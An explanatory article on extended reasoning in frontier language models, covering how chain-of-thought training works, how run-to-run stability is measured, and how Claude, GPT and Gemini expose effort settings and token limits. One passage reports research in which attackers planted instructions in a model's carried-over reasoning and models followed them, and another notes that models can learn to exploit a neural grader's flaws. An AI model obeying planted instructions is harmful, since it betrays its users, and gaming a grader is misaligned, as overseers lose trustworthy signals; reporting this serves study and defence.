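# Extended reasoning modes in frontier AI models, and whether longer reasoning makes them less stable

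## What is extended reasoning, and what would make it unstable?

In extended reasoning, a large language model writes a long stretch of working text before it gives its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that do this and let users adjust the amount. The working text usually improves accuracy on mathematics, science and programming questions. It also makes answers slower and more expensive, and some researchers have found that a model's errors become less predictable, or more frequent, as the text grows. People often combine these findings into one claim, that longer reasoning makes answers less stable. That claim has several versions, and a result that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

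### From tokens to chains of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, two runs, or separate attempts at the same prompt, can differ at a single word and go on to use different methods and reach different answers.

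The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Lowering it used to be the standard advice for getting repeatable answers, but that option is disappearing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers moving to Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest general-release model, should omit temperature and related sampling settings from their requests, and some values produce an error.

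Until 2024, chat models began their answers at once. Jack Rae, the technical lead for thinking in Google's Gemini models, explained the drawback in a talk, AI Engineer's *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* (2025). The model makes one pass through the layers of its network before it starts to answer, and that pass is a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. A larger model does more computation per pass, but no more for a hard request than for an easy one. The remedy was to have the model write intermediate text before answering. Each new token brings another pass through the network, with everything written so far available as input. This loop can run for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, and the model learns in training when to end it. Rae showed an early example in which a model working on a number-prediction puzzle wrote down a guess at the formula, tested it, found that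 it failed and tried something else.

The text a model writes to itself as it reasons is its chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and the tokens in it are reasoning tokens. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. In its current developer guide, OpenAI says its models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer. Its API does not return these tokens, but OpenAI bills for them at the same rate as ordinary output.

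### From o1 to models that always reason

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, having used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make the model produce long chains of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) takes its main evidence from AIME, an exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools. GPT-4o, the company's existing chat model, solved an average of 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one run per problem. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more test-time compute, the computation used to produce an answer. Users saw only the model's own summary of its chain of thought.

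Anthropic followed on 24 February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose users could switch an "extended thinking mode" on and off. Developers could also set a thinking budget, a fixed number of reasoning tokens. In *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic stressed that the switch gave the same model more time rather than bringing in a different model. Accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling produced a roughly equal gain. Anthropic argued that reasoning belonged inside the general model and should not be a separate product. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could search the web or run code in the middle of their reasoning. OpenAI (2025) said at the time that it would similarly merge its reasoning line with its GPT line.

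Google added a second way to use more computation with Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 that it opened to subscribers of its $250-a-month plan on 1 August 2025 (Willison, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, 2025). According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the mode generates many ideas in parallel and then revises or combines them. Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025) describes the December 2025 version in similar terms. Anthropic's researchers had already distinguished serial test-time compute, which lengthens one chain, from parallel test-time compute, which produces several chains and picks among their answers. A mode that uses more parallel compute therefore need not make any single chain longer.

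By late 2026, separate reasoning models have largely disappeared. OpenAI has deprecated both o1 and o3, and its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, rejects any request that sets reasoning effort to "none". Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer tries to turn thinking off or set a fixed token budget. Both controls have been replaced by an effort setting with levels from low to max. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release of Google's current frontier model on 10 November. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort on questions that people typically answer in a minute or two, and it used 6,616 reasoning tokens on average. For at least two of these flagships, customers can therefore compare different amounts of reasoning but can no longer test the model without it.

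### Four things "unstable" can mean

"Unstable" most often means inconsistent from run to run. A model asked the same question ten times might give seven right answers and three wrong ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give an example from a safety questionnaire in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run to a question about disconnection.

A model can also answer one wording of a question consistently and fail on another. To catch this, Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote their 544 test questions in families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, while keeping the logic and difficulty the same. Some of the edits change the correct answer, so the test covers slightly more than paraphrasing. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of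 the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models failed it in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 runs for the other three questions combined.

A model's answer can also change within a single chain, when the model writes down a candidate answer, keeps going and replaces it with a better or worse one. It is hard to establish how often this happens in commercial models because their makers hide the chains. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that when models re-examine their work during a chain, they mostly confirm what they already had and rarely alter the final answer. But among 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all by small models, Kelly and colleagues counted 42 in which the visible response derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

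Finally, people call a model unstable when its accuracy falls as its reasoning gets longer, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. This pattern concerns the level of performance, not its spread. For example, a model whose long chains always end in the same wrong answer is inaccurate but repeatable. Overthinking is a looser word for reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. It covers both chains that do harm and chains that only waste tokens, so a report of overthinking doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy fell.

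### Being right once and being right every time

Two measures with similar names describe how far runs agree on the correct answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs are correct. With a single run, both equal ordinary accuracy, but the gap between them widens quickly as k grows. The following figures assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of success.

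| Accuracy of one run | pass@4 | pass^4 | Sixteen correct runs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 100% | 96% | 85% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 81% | 44% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 66% | 19% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% | 3% |

The right measure depends on whether anyone can check the output. A mathematician with proof-checking software can run a model many times and keep the one proof that passes, so pass@k suits this work. Pass^k is the better measure for a service that answers customers without review, because any wrong answer goes straight to a customer.

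Researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. Kelly and colleagues drew six runs per question and calculated the results for every possible set of four. If five of the six runs are correct, accuracy is 83%. Every set of four includes at least one correct run, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 possible sets leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 33%.

Their strictest score requires four correct runs on each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in total. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Models with similar single-run accuracy can differ much more in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single runs and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

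### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

The table assumes that runs are independent, which often isn't true in practice. A model that is always right on 95 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other five has an accuracy of 95% and a pass^4 of 95%, because it repeats every mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to that pattern. It scored 97.8% on single runs and 97.5% on pass^4, where independent errors at the same rate would have given about 91.5%. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent. Its pass@4 was 83.6% and its pass^4 was 52.6%, so on many questions it was right in some runs and wrong in others.

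Statisticians divide error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. If the answer is C, a model that picks B every time shows pure bias, while one that scatters its choices over B, C and D shows a good deal of variance. Taking the most common answer from many runs can cancel variance but cannot reduce bias. In OpenAI's own figures for o1, a vote among 64 runs raised the score on AIME from 74% to 83%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote raised it only from 77.3% to 78.0%, which suggests that o1 made most of its mistakes there repeatedly. Across the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, the shortfall on the strict score came in roughly equal parts from questions that a model failed in all six runs and questions that it failed in only some.

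Hägele and colleagues measure this with error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's total error that is variance. It ranges from 0 (every error repeats) to 1 (none does). Because it is a share, it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. For example, if longer reasoning removes half of the repeating errors and leaves the random ones unchanged, the model makes fewer mistakes in total but its error-incoherence goes up.

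### Longer than what?

"Longer reasoning" is as loose a term as "unstable", and the choice of comparison can reverse the result. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more incoherent in runs that happened to be long, but less incoherent when they gave the model a larger reasoning budget.

Raising the effort setting, or the budget on older models, is the comparison nearest to a controlled experiment, because the experimenter picks the level and keeps the question and model the same. It is also the only choice that customers face. But it measures the effect of the setting, and reasoning length follows the setting only loosely. OpenAI notes that, at every level, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

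Runs at the same setting also vary in length by chance, so Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length and compared the longer half with the shorter half. Question difficulty cannot explain a gap between the halves, since both contain the same questions. But early mistakes might explain it, if the model makes a run longer by trying to fix them. Because the researchers did not assign the lengths, the comparison is better evidence that long runs are a warning sign than that length does harm.

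Researchers can also stop a single chain of reasoning at several points, ask for an answer at each, and check whether the later answers are better. This comes closest to testing whether the model should have stopped sooner. However, it requires access to the chain, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. An answer forced partway through may also differ from the one the model would have given if it had stopped there on its own.

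The easiest way to study the effect of reasoning length is to plot accuracy against length across different questions, but this is also the weakest comparison. Accuracy nearly always looks worse at the long end, which is little evidence of what length does. For example, a model might spend 500 tokens on an easy question and get it right in 98% of runs, then spend 8,000 on a hard one and get it right in 60%. If the same model would have been right in only 30% of runs on the hard question when limited to 500 tokens, the extra reasoning doubled its accuracy there, even though the plot slopes down.

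Anthropic explains that Claude's thinking is adaptive, meaning the model determines whether and how much to think for each request, so long reasoning chains are concentrated on hard questions by design. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length selects for difficulty, so their comparison of longer and shorter reasoning on the same question is stronger evidence than their sorted charts.

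An analyst also can't correct the sorted chart by using length as a measure of difficulty and subtracting it out, because length tracks difficulty too roughly. Among the studies that Hu and colleagues survey, one found that models reason longer as problems get harder, but reason less on the hardest ones, even with plenty of tokens left. Another found that the length of a trace often reflects how far a problem is from the training data, regardless of the problem's inherent complexity. A study therefore has to hold the question fixed to learn what extra reasoning does to an answer.

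## How are models trained to reason at length?

The usual training method also compares several runs on the same question. The model attempts the question several times, software checks the final answers, and an update makes the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody tells the model how long to reason. The most detailed public account comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, gives the formulas, rewards and length limits used in training.

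OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published their training questions, reward rules and length limits the way DeepSeek did. OpenAI described o1's training as large-scale reinforcement learning but did not share the method (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *s1*). Findings from DeepSeek's method and its open successors may well apply to GPT, Claude and Gemini, but outsiders can't check.

### Scoring a chain by its answer

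Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text. They gave it a short instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They then trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The method needs questions whose answers software can check. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to mark them. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and programs had to pass a set of test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for using the tags correctly. Neither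 reward depended on the length of the reasoning or on whether its steps made sense. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning, because over a long training run a model can learn to exploit the grader's flaws.

At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 chains for each of 32 questions. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then gave every chain an advantage, a number that expresses how much better it did than the rest of its group:

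advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight chains for one question and two of them reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right chain gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong chain gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two right chains and lowers it in the six wrong ones, within limits that stop a single step from changing the model too much. If all eight chains are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

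Every token in a reasoning chain gets the same advantage. Training therefore rewards a pointless detour in a correct reasoning chain as much as the decisive step, and penalizes a sound step in an incorrect one as much as the mistake.

GRPO replaced an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partial response. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this prediction is especially hard for long chains, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. PPO also usually applies a small penalty at each token for straying from the starting model. These penalties add up over a response, which may discourage length. GRPO was therefore better suited to long chains than PPO, although DeepSeek's reward did not explicitly favor them.

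### Longer chains, better answers

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response to the training questions grew throughout, into the thousands of tokens. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Some of the growth in length came from raising the limit on responses. At step 8,200 the team doubled it from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped.

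The text also changed. In one example, a partly trained version worked through several lines of algebra, wrote "Wait, wait", mentioned an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation. The researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These counts are only a rough guide, though, because longer responses have more room for such words, and the spike in "wait" began around when the team raised the length limit.

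Some of these habits were present before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and it already wrote things like "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. A survey by Hu and colleagues describes related evidence that base models gain from this training if they already check their work, backtrack and set sub-goals, but struggle to benefit if they don't. In some of the training runs the survey covers, responses got shorter before they got longer.

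Researchers still dispute whether the training adds ability or brings out what the base model could already do. One study in the survey found that, with enough attempts per question, the base model's pass@k catches up with the trained model's. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly narrows the range of answers, so the trained model usually finds solutions that the base model found only occasionally. That would make the model more consistent even as its chains of thought grow longer. In other studies, trained models found solutions that the base model never produced, and later work suggests that this depends on whether the model learned the basic skills beforehand.

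R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the released product, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational, first-person reasoning. It then applied more reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 further examples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly higher than R1-Zero. DeepSeek warns that the lively first-person style reflects its design choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. It also admits that R1 still reasons too much on simple questions.

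### Why wrong chains grow

Some of the growth in length may come from how the training update is calculated. The common form of GRPO divides each chain's contribution by the number of tokens in the chain. Suppose two of the wrong chains from the example above, each with an advantage of −0.58, have 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Each token in the short chain then carries a penalty of 0.00058, and each token in the long one carries a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages short wrong chains much more strongly than long ones, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right chains, tokens in short chains get more credit, which favours brevity.

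Liu and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a fix, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of by each chain's length. It also omits division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the chains get right. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method. With both, responses lengthened as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept lengthening after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter without lowering overall performance.

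The bias also occurs in PPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they examined, although the PPO formula does not call for it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the effect by varying the training data, and found that a model trained on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on right ones. This fits the explanation that the pressure towards length comes from the wrong responses.

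It is less clear how much the bias contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's response length. Liu and colleagues say only that this growth "may also" reflect the bias, and the objective DeepSeek published does not divide by response length. For models that were trained with that division, the bias complicates comparisons of long and short runs on the same question. These models learned to write at length when they are wrong, so their long runs would contain more errors even if the extra length did no harm.

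Dr. GRPO is now one of several standard variants. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it when responses keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

### Cutting a chain short, or making it continue

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to get a model that reasons at length and improves when it uses more tokens. They collected 1,000 difficult and varied questions, with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model to imitate the traces, without reinforcement learning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Only about 54% of the traces reached the right answer, which the team accepted because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning more than the answers. The team suspects that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its original training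 data and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the skill.

The team controlled length with a technique it named budget forcing. If a chain of reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to give its best answer so far. If the model produces that marker too early, the software replaces it with the word "Wait". In the team's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

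Prompting the model for a certain length worked badly. The model could not reliably count its own tokens. When the researchers specified a number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

Forcing the model to continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and the researchers warn that suppressing the stop marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) re-analysed the results and concluded that most, and perhaps all, of s1's rising curve came from cutting chains short. Loosening the limit raises accuracy from a low level, but only back to what the model could do without a limit. Repeated "Waits" had erratic effects, with the fourth raising s1's score and the fifth lowering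 it. Later researchers have used forced continuation to test whether extra reasoning does harm.

Muennighoff and colleagues also resampled reasoning chains until every one fitted under a given length limit, without cutting any short. Accuracy was higher with tighter limits, whereas it had risen with length when the researchers imposed the length themselves. In one problem they inspected, the shorter chain went straight to the right approach while the longer one kept backtracking. They suggest that short chains tend to be those that were on the right track from the start.

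### Teaching a model when to stop

Budget forcing controls the length of reasoning from outside, after training. Other methods change the training reward so that the model learns to stop by itself. A simple version adds a bonus for correct answers whose reasoning is short compared with others on the same question. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a bonus of 0.2 for the shortest correct chain of reasoning in each group, with proportionally less for longer correct ones. If the shortest correct chain has 2,000 tokens, a correct one with 8,000 earns 0.05. The standard adjusts to difficulty, because even the shortest correct chain may be long on a hard question.

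The researchers, from the American bank Capital One, compared this bonus with their own method, DASH. Models often write down a candidate answer and then keep reasoning. DASH uses software to find these candidates, check each one against the correct answer and divide the chain into segments between them. If a chain reached the right answer after 3,000 tokens and then switched to a wrong one, GRPO would penalise every token, while DASH would give a little credit to the reasoning that found the answer and penalise the part that led away from it. The credit also shrinks each time the model confirms the same right answer again, so that training does not encourage endless rechecking.

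The table gives their results for a model with four billion parameters. The average covers four mathematics benchmarks, including the two AIME exams.

| Training method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.65% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 56.95% | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 56.88% | 58.5% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.48% | 62.1% | 47.2% |
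| Dr. GRPO | 58.13% | 62.2% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.45% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

The brevity bonus left the average score almost unchanged but lowered the AIME 2024 score below the original model's. Lee and colleagues attribute this loss to a weaker ability to recover from wrong intermediate answers. DASH combined with Dr. GRPO had the best average, though the margins are small and Dr. GRPO alone did better on AIME 2025. Removing the length bias helped GRPO more than adding DASH did. On a larger 14-billion-parameter model, however, DASH raised GRPO's average by about four points. Correct reasoning chains from the DASH model contained about twice as many cases of noticing and resolving a contradiction as those from the GRPO model, so DASH did not work simply by making the model reconsider less.

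A length reward can also keep other parts of training from reducing accuracy. *RPO* (2026), which speeds up training by working on partial chains, found that its method could reduce accuracy without a length-aware reward set within each group. With that reward, the method beat ordinary GRPO on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training a model under a fixed token limit improves its accuracy within that limit but reduces test-time scaling, the further gains it would otherwise make from a larger allowance. Appending "Wait" to the trained model's reasoning chains made it write more but did not recover those gains. How much a model benefits from extra reasoning therefore depends partly on the token limits used in its training, which commercial developers do not publish.

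## How do current products decide how long a model thinks?

Training makes a model tend to write long chains of reasoning for some requests and short ones for others. Companies add two controls. An effort setting adjusts roughly how much the model reasons, and a token limit cuts off the output if it runs too long. The model ends its reasoning on its own unless it reaches that limit first.

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' emails, and a customer asks for a refund because her parcel came late. The model has to get the delivery date through a tool call, which is a request for the shop's software to look something up, and then apply the refund policy and write a reply. Claude, GPT and Gemini all handle this in broadly the same way, but the details affect how much reasoning the shop gets and whether it gets a reply at all.

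### Claude: from a budget to adaptive thinking

On older Claude models, the shop's developer would have set a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that Claude then reasoned on every request, but the budget was a target, not a strict cap, and Claude could stop reasoning long before using it up. Anthropic suggested starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones. It deprecated the budget on its 4.6 models, and models from 4.7 onwards reject it.

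The replacement is adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five effort levels. At low, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at medium it may skip it. At high, the default on most models, Claude reasons on most requests that benefit from it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Xhigh produces deeper reasoning, and max sets no limit on its length. Even at max, Anthropic does not guarantee that Claude will reason about a given request.

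The effort level reaches the model as part of the prompt, so Claude processes it along with the customer's email. Anthropic can store its processing of a prompt and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text, but changing the effort level changes that text. In Anthropic's demonstration, lowering the effort from medium to low between two questions about a novel meant the system had to reprocess 3,546 stored tokens.

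Plain instructions in the prompt can also change how much Claude reasons. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" when a message needs care, or telling Claude to answer directly when it doesn't. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording, and that Haiku 5.5 does not reliably reason less when told to.

In the refund case, Claude would probably do most of its reasoning when the email arrives. It can also reason between tool calls, for instance if the delivery record shows two parcels. But Anthropic notes that Claude may not reason at all on requests that only process a tool's result, even at xhigh and max. Claude also tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows. If the customer writes back six times, Claude may reason less about her last question than her first, even though the shop hasn't changed the setting.

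The only hard cap is max_tokens, which limits the combined length of the reasoning and reply in each request. Every tool result starts a new request, so the cap does not limit the total number of tokens used to deal with the email.

### GPT: carried-over reasoning and lost answers

OpenAI's reasoning effort scale has seven levels: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model supports only some of them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra don't support it either. A developer who wants replies without reasoning therefore has to choose a cheaper or older model.

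OpenAI suggests low reasoning effort for customer support, medium for most work, and xhigh only where the developer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra time and cost. Some models also offer a pro mode, which does more work per answer and is set separately from the effort level. If the developer allows it, GPT-6 models can keep reasoning while other software does a task, such as looking up a customer's parcel.

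Now suppose the customer asks a second question about another parcel. With models older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI by default gave the model the earlier messages but not the reasoning behind them, so the model had to interpret the refund policy again. GPT-5.6 models by default also receive the reasoning from earlier turns, which OpenAI calls persisted reasoning. Developers can turn this feature off on models that support it. Persisted reasoning works only within a model family, so a shop that switches from GPT-5.6 to GPT-5.5 partway through a conversation loses the earlier reasoning. Anthropic has made a similar change. Claude Opus 4.5 and all Claude models numbered 4.6 or higher keep their earlier reasoning, and Anthropic charges for it again as input.

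Persisted reasoning should help a model stick to one interpretation of the policy throughout a conversation, but it could also preserve a mistake. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, described research in which attackers planted instructions in carried-over reasoning. Models were much more likely to follow instructions placed there, apparently because they treated the reasoning as their own work. They may also trust their own earlier errors in the same way, though the attack did not test that. Benchmarks made of isolated questions can't detect either effect.

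The shop may also get no answer at all. OpenAI's token limit, max_output_tokens, counts reasoning and reply together, as Anthropic's does. If the model reaches the limit before starting the reply, the shop receives a response marked "incomplete" with no text, and still pays for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A refund email might take 150 tokens, so nearly all of that reserve is for reasoning.

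Truncation can also distort research. Anthropic warns that Claude is more likely to exhaust its limit at high effort and above. If an experimenter raises the effort but keeps a tight limit, more responses will end without an answer. Scoring those as wrong would make accuracy appear to fall with longer reasoning, even if the answers the model finished were as good as before.

### Gemini: thinking levels, and what Carbon adds

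Google also moved from budgets to levels. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers could set a thinking budget of up to 32,768 tokens. If they didn't, the model adjusted the budget automatically, up to 8,192 tokens. Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists three thinking levels for Gemini 4 Argon, the first model in the Gemini 4 family: low, medium (the default) and high. Some Gemini 3 models also have a "minimal" level, which Google has dropped from Gemini 4.

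Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* says the thinking level limits how deeply a model reasons, and that each level is a relative allowance rather than a guaranteed number of tokens. Google Cloud adds that, at any setting, a model may answer some requests without reasoning, and tells developers to write software that can handle this.

Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that Google's servers enforce the token limit, which does not change how the model allocates its reasoning. If the shop sets a limit of 1,000 tokens to save money, Gemini will start the same chain of reasoning as before, and the servers will stop it at 1,000. Google therefore advises customers who want to save money to lower the thinking level and leave the limit generous. Gemini's reasoning is passed between turns as an encrypted "thought signature". Google's servers can manage these signatures, but a shop that stores its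 own conversations must send each one back unaltered.

Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model, on 28 October. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) emphasised cybersecurity and long tasks. A select group of cybersecurity defenders had access first. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the general release in November extended access to developers, businesses and subscribers to AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the US. The model launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices were set to double on 1 December.

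Carbon has the same prices, thinking levels and default as Argon, so it may just be Argon with more thinking. Willison quotes Google as saying that Argon responds faster than Carbon and has "lower token spend per turn". He also asked each Gemini 4 model then available to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, once at every thinking level. The table shows how many output tokens each used, counting both the reasoning and the code for the drawing.

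| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,153 | 11,020 | 20,305 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10,177 | 11,090 | 17,158 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2,996 | 3,964 | 5,311 |

Carbon used 18% more tokens than Argon at the high level, about the same number at medium and 10% fewer at low. If Carbon were simply Argon with longer reasoning chains, it should have used more at every level, but these are single runs of one task, so they can't rule that out. Google's technical documentation was little help at launch. In early November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had an entry for Argon, updated on 13 October, but none for Carbon.

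The drawing test is better evidence that level names mean little across models. Hydrogen, a cheaper model, used far fewer tokens at its high level than Carbon did at its low level.

### The three systems side by side

| | Claude | GPT | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | low, medium, high, xhigh, max; some models lack some | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; varies by model | low, medium, high |
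| Default | high on most models; medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | medium on GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models | medium on Carbon and Argon |
| Turning reasoning off | impossible on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and Opus 5.5 | impossible on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | no "off" among the levels |
| Hard cap | max_tokens, per request | max_output_tokens, per response | max_output_tokens, per response |
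| Reasoning from earlier turns | kept on Opus 4.5 and models from 4.6 | kept by default on GPT-5.6; a setting on some other models | kept through encrypted signatures |

Claude models differ in how far developers can turn reasoning off. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a guide to the settings in the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, Inspect, lists several Claude models on which thinking is always on. Developers can't disable it, though the model may still answer an easy request without using it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes the reasoning at the start but leaves short notes between tool calls. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 let developers turn reasoning off, but only at high effort or below.

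### A setting is guidance, not an amount

Reasoning length follows the effort setting only loosely. UK AISI warns that the setting limits how much GPT-5.6 reasons but does not guarantee a minimum. On a prompt the model treats as easy, it may produce no reasoning tokens, even at the higher effort levels. A developer who sets high effort as a precaution may therefore get no extra checking on questions that look easy but aren't.

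Some customers have set the thinking level to low and still received very long chains of reasoning. One of them, in a post on Google's developer forum, *thinkingLevel* (2026), analysed 391 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash over two days in June. Most calls used between 700 and 2,000 reasoning tokens, but 40 of them, about 10%, used more than 10,000 each and accounted for 90% of the total. In one of these, a 42-token prompt asked for a single web address, and the model generated 63,853 reasoning tokens without returning an answer. Loeber, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Developer Guide*, gives the model's maximum output as 65,000 tokens, so the chain probably continued until it reached that limit.

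The log's author says that every call used the low setting, but also mentions adding it "mid-way upon discovery", so some of the long chains may have come from the default setting, medium. Another customer gave a cleaner comparison in a reply in the same thread, after sending nine similar requests to a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at low and what appear to be the same nine at medium.

| Setting | Reasoning tokens, fewest to most | Total for nine requests |
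|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 to 62,915 | 135,104 |
| Medium | 649 to 1,339 | 8,934 |

The higher setting used about a fifteenth as many tokens as the low setting. Two runaway chains, both of which ended in an answer, account for most of the difference, but the typical request was also longer at low, with a median of 2,024 tokens against 1,059 at the higher setting. These results show that a lower setting can produce longer and much less predictable chains. They come from nine requests by one customer, so they can't show how common the problem is, and the models are older than Gemini 4.

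Another Gemini customer had priced a service on the assumption that the low setting would use 300 to 500 reasoning tokens. The customer reported in *"Low" Reasoning Instability & Output Budget Cannibalization (Gemini 3.0 Pro)* that Gemini 3 Pro often used more than 1,000, which left less room for the reply because reasoning and the reply share a token limit.

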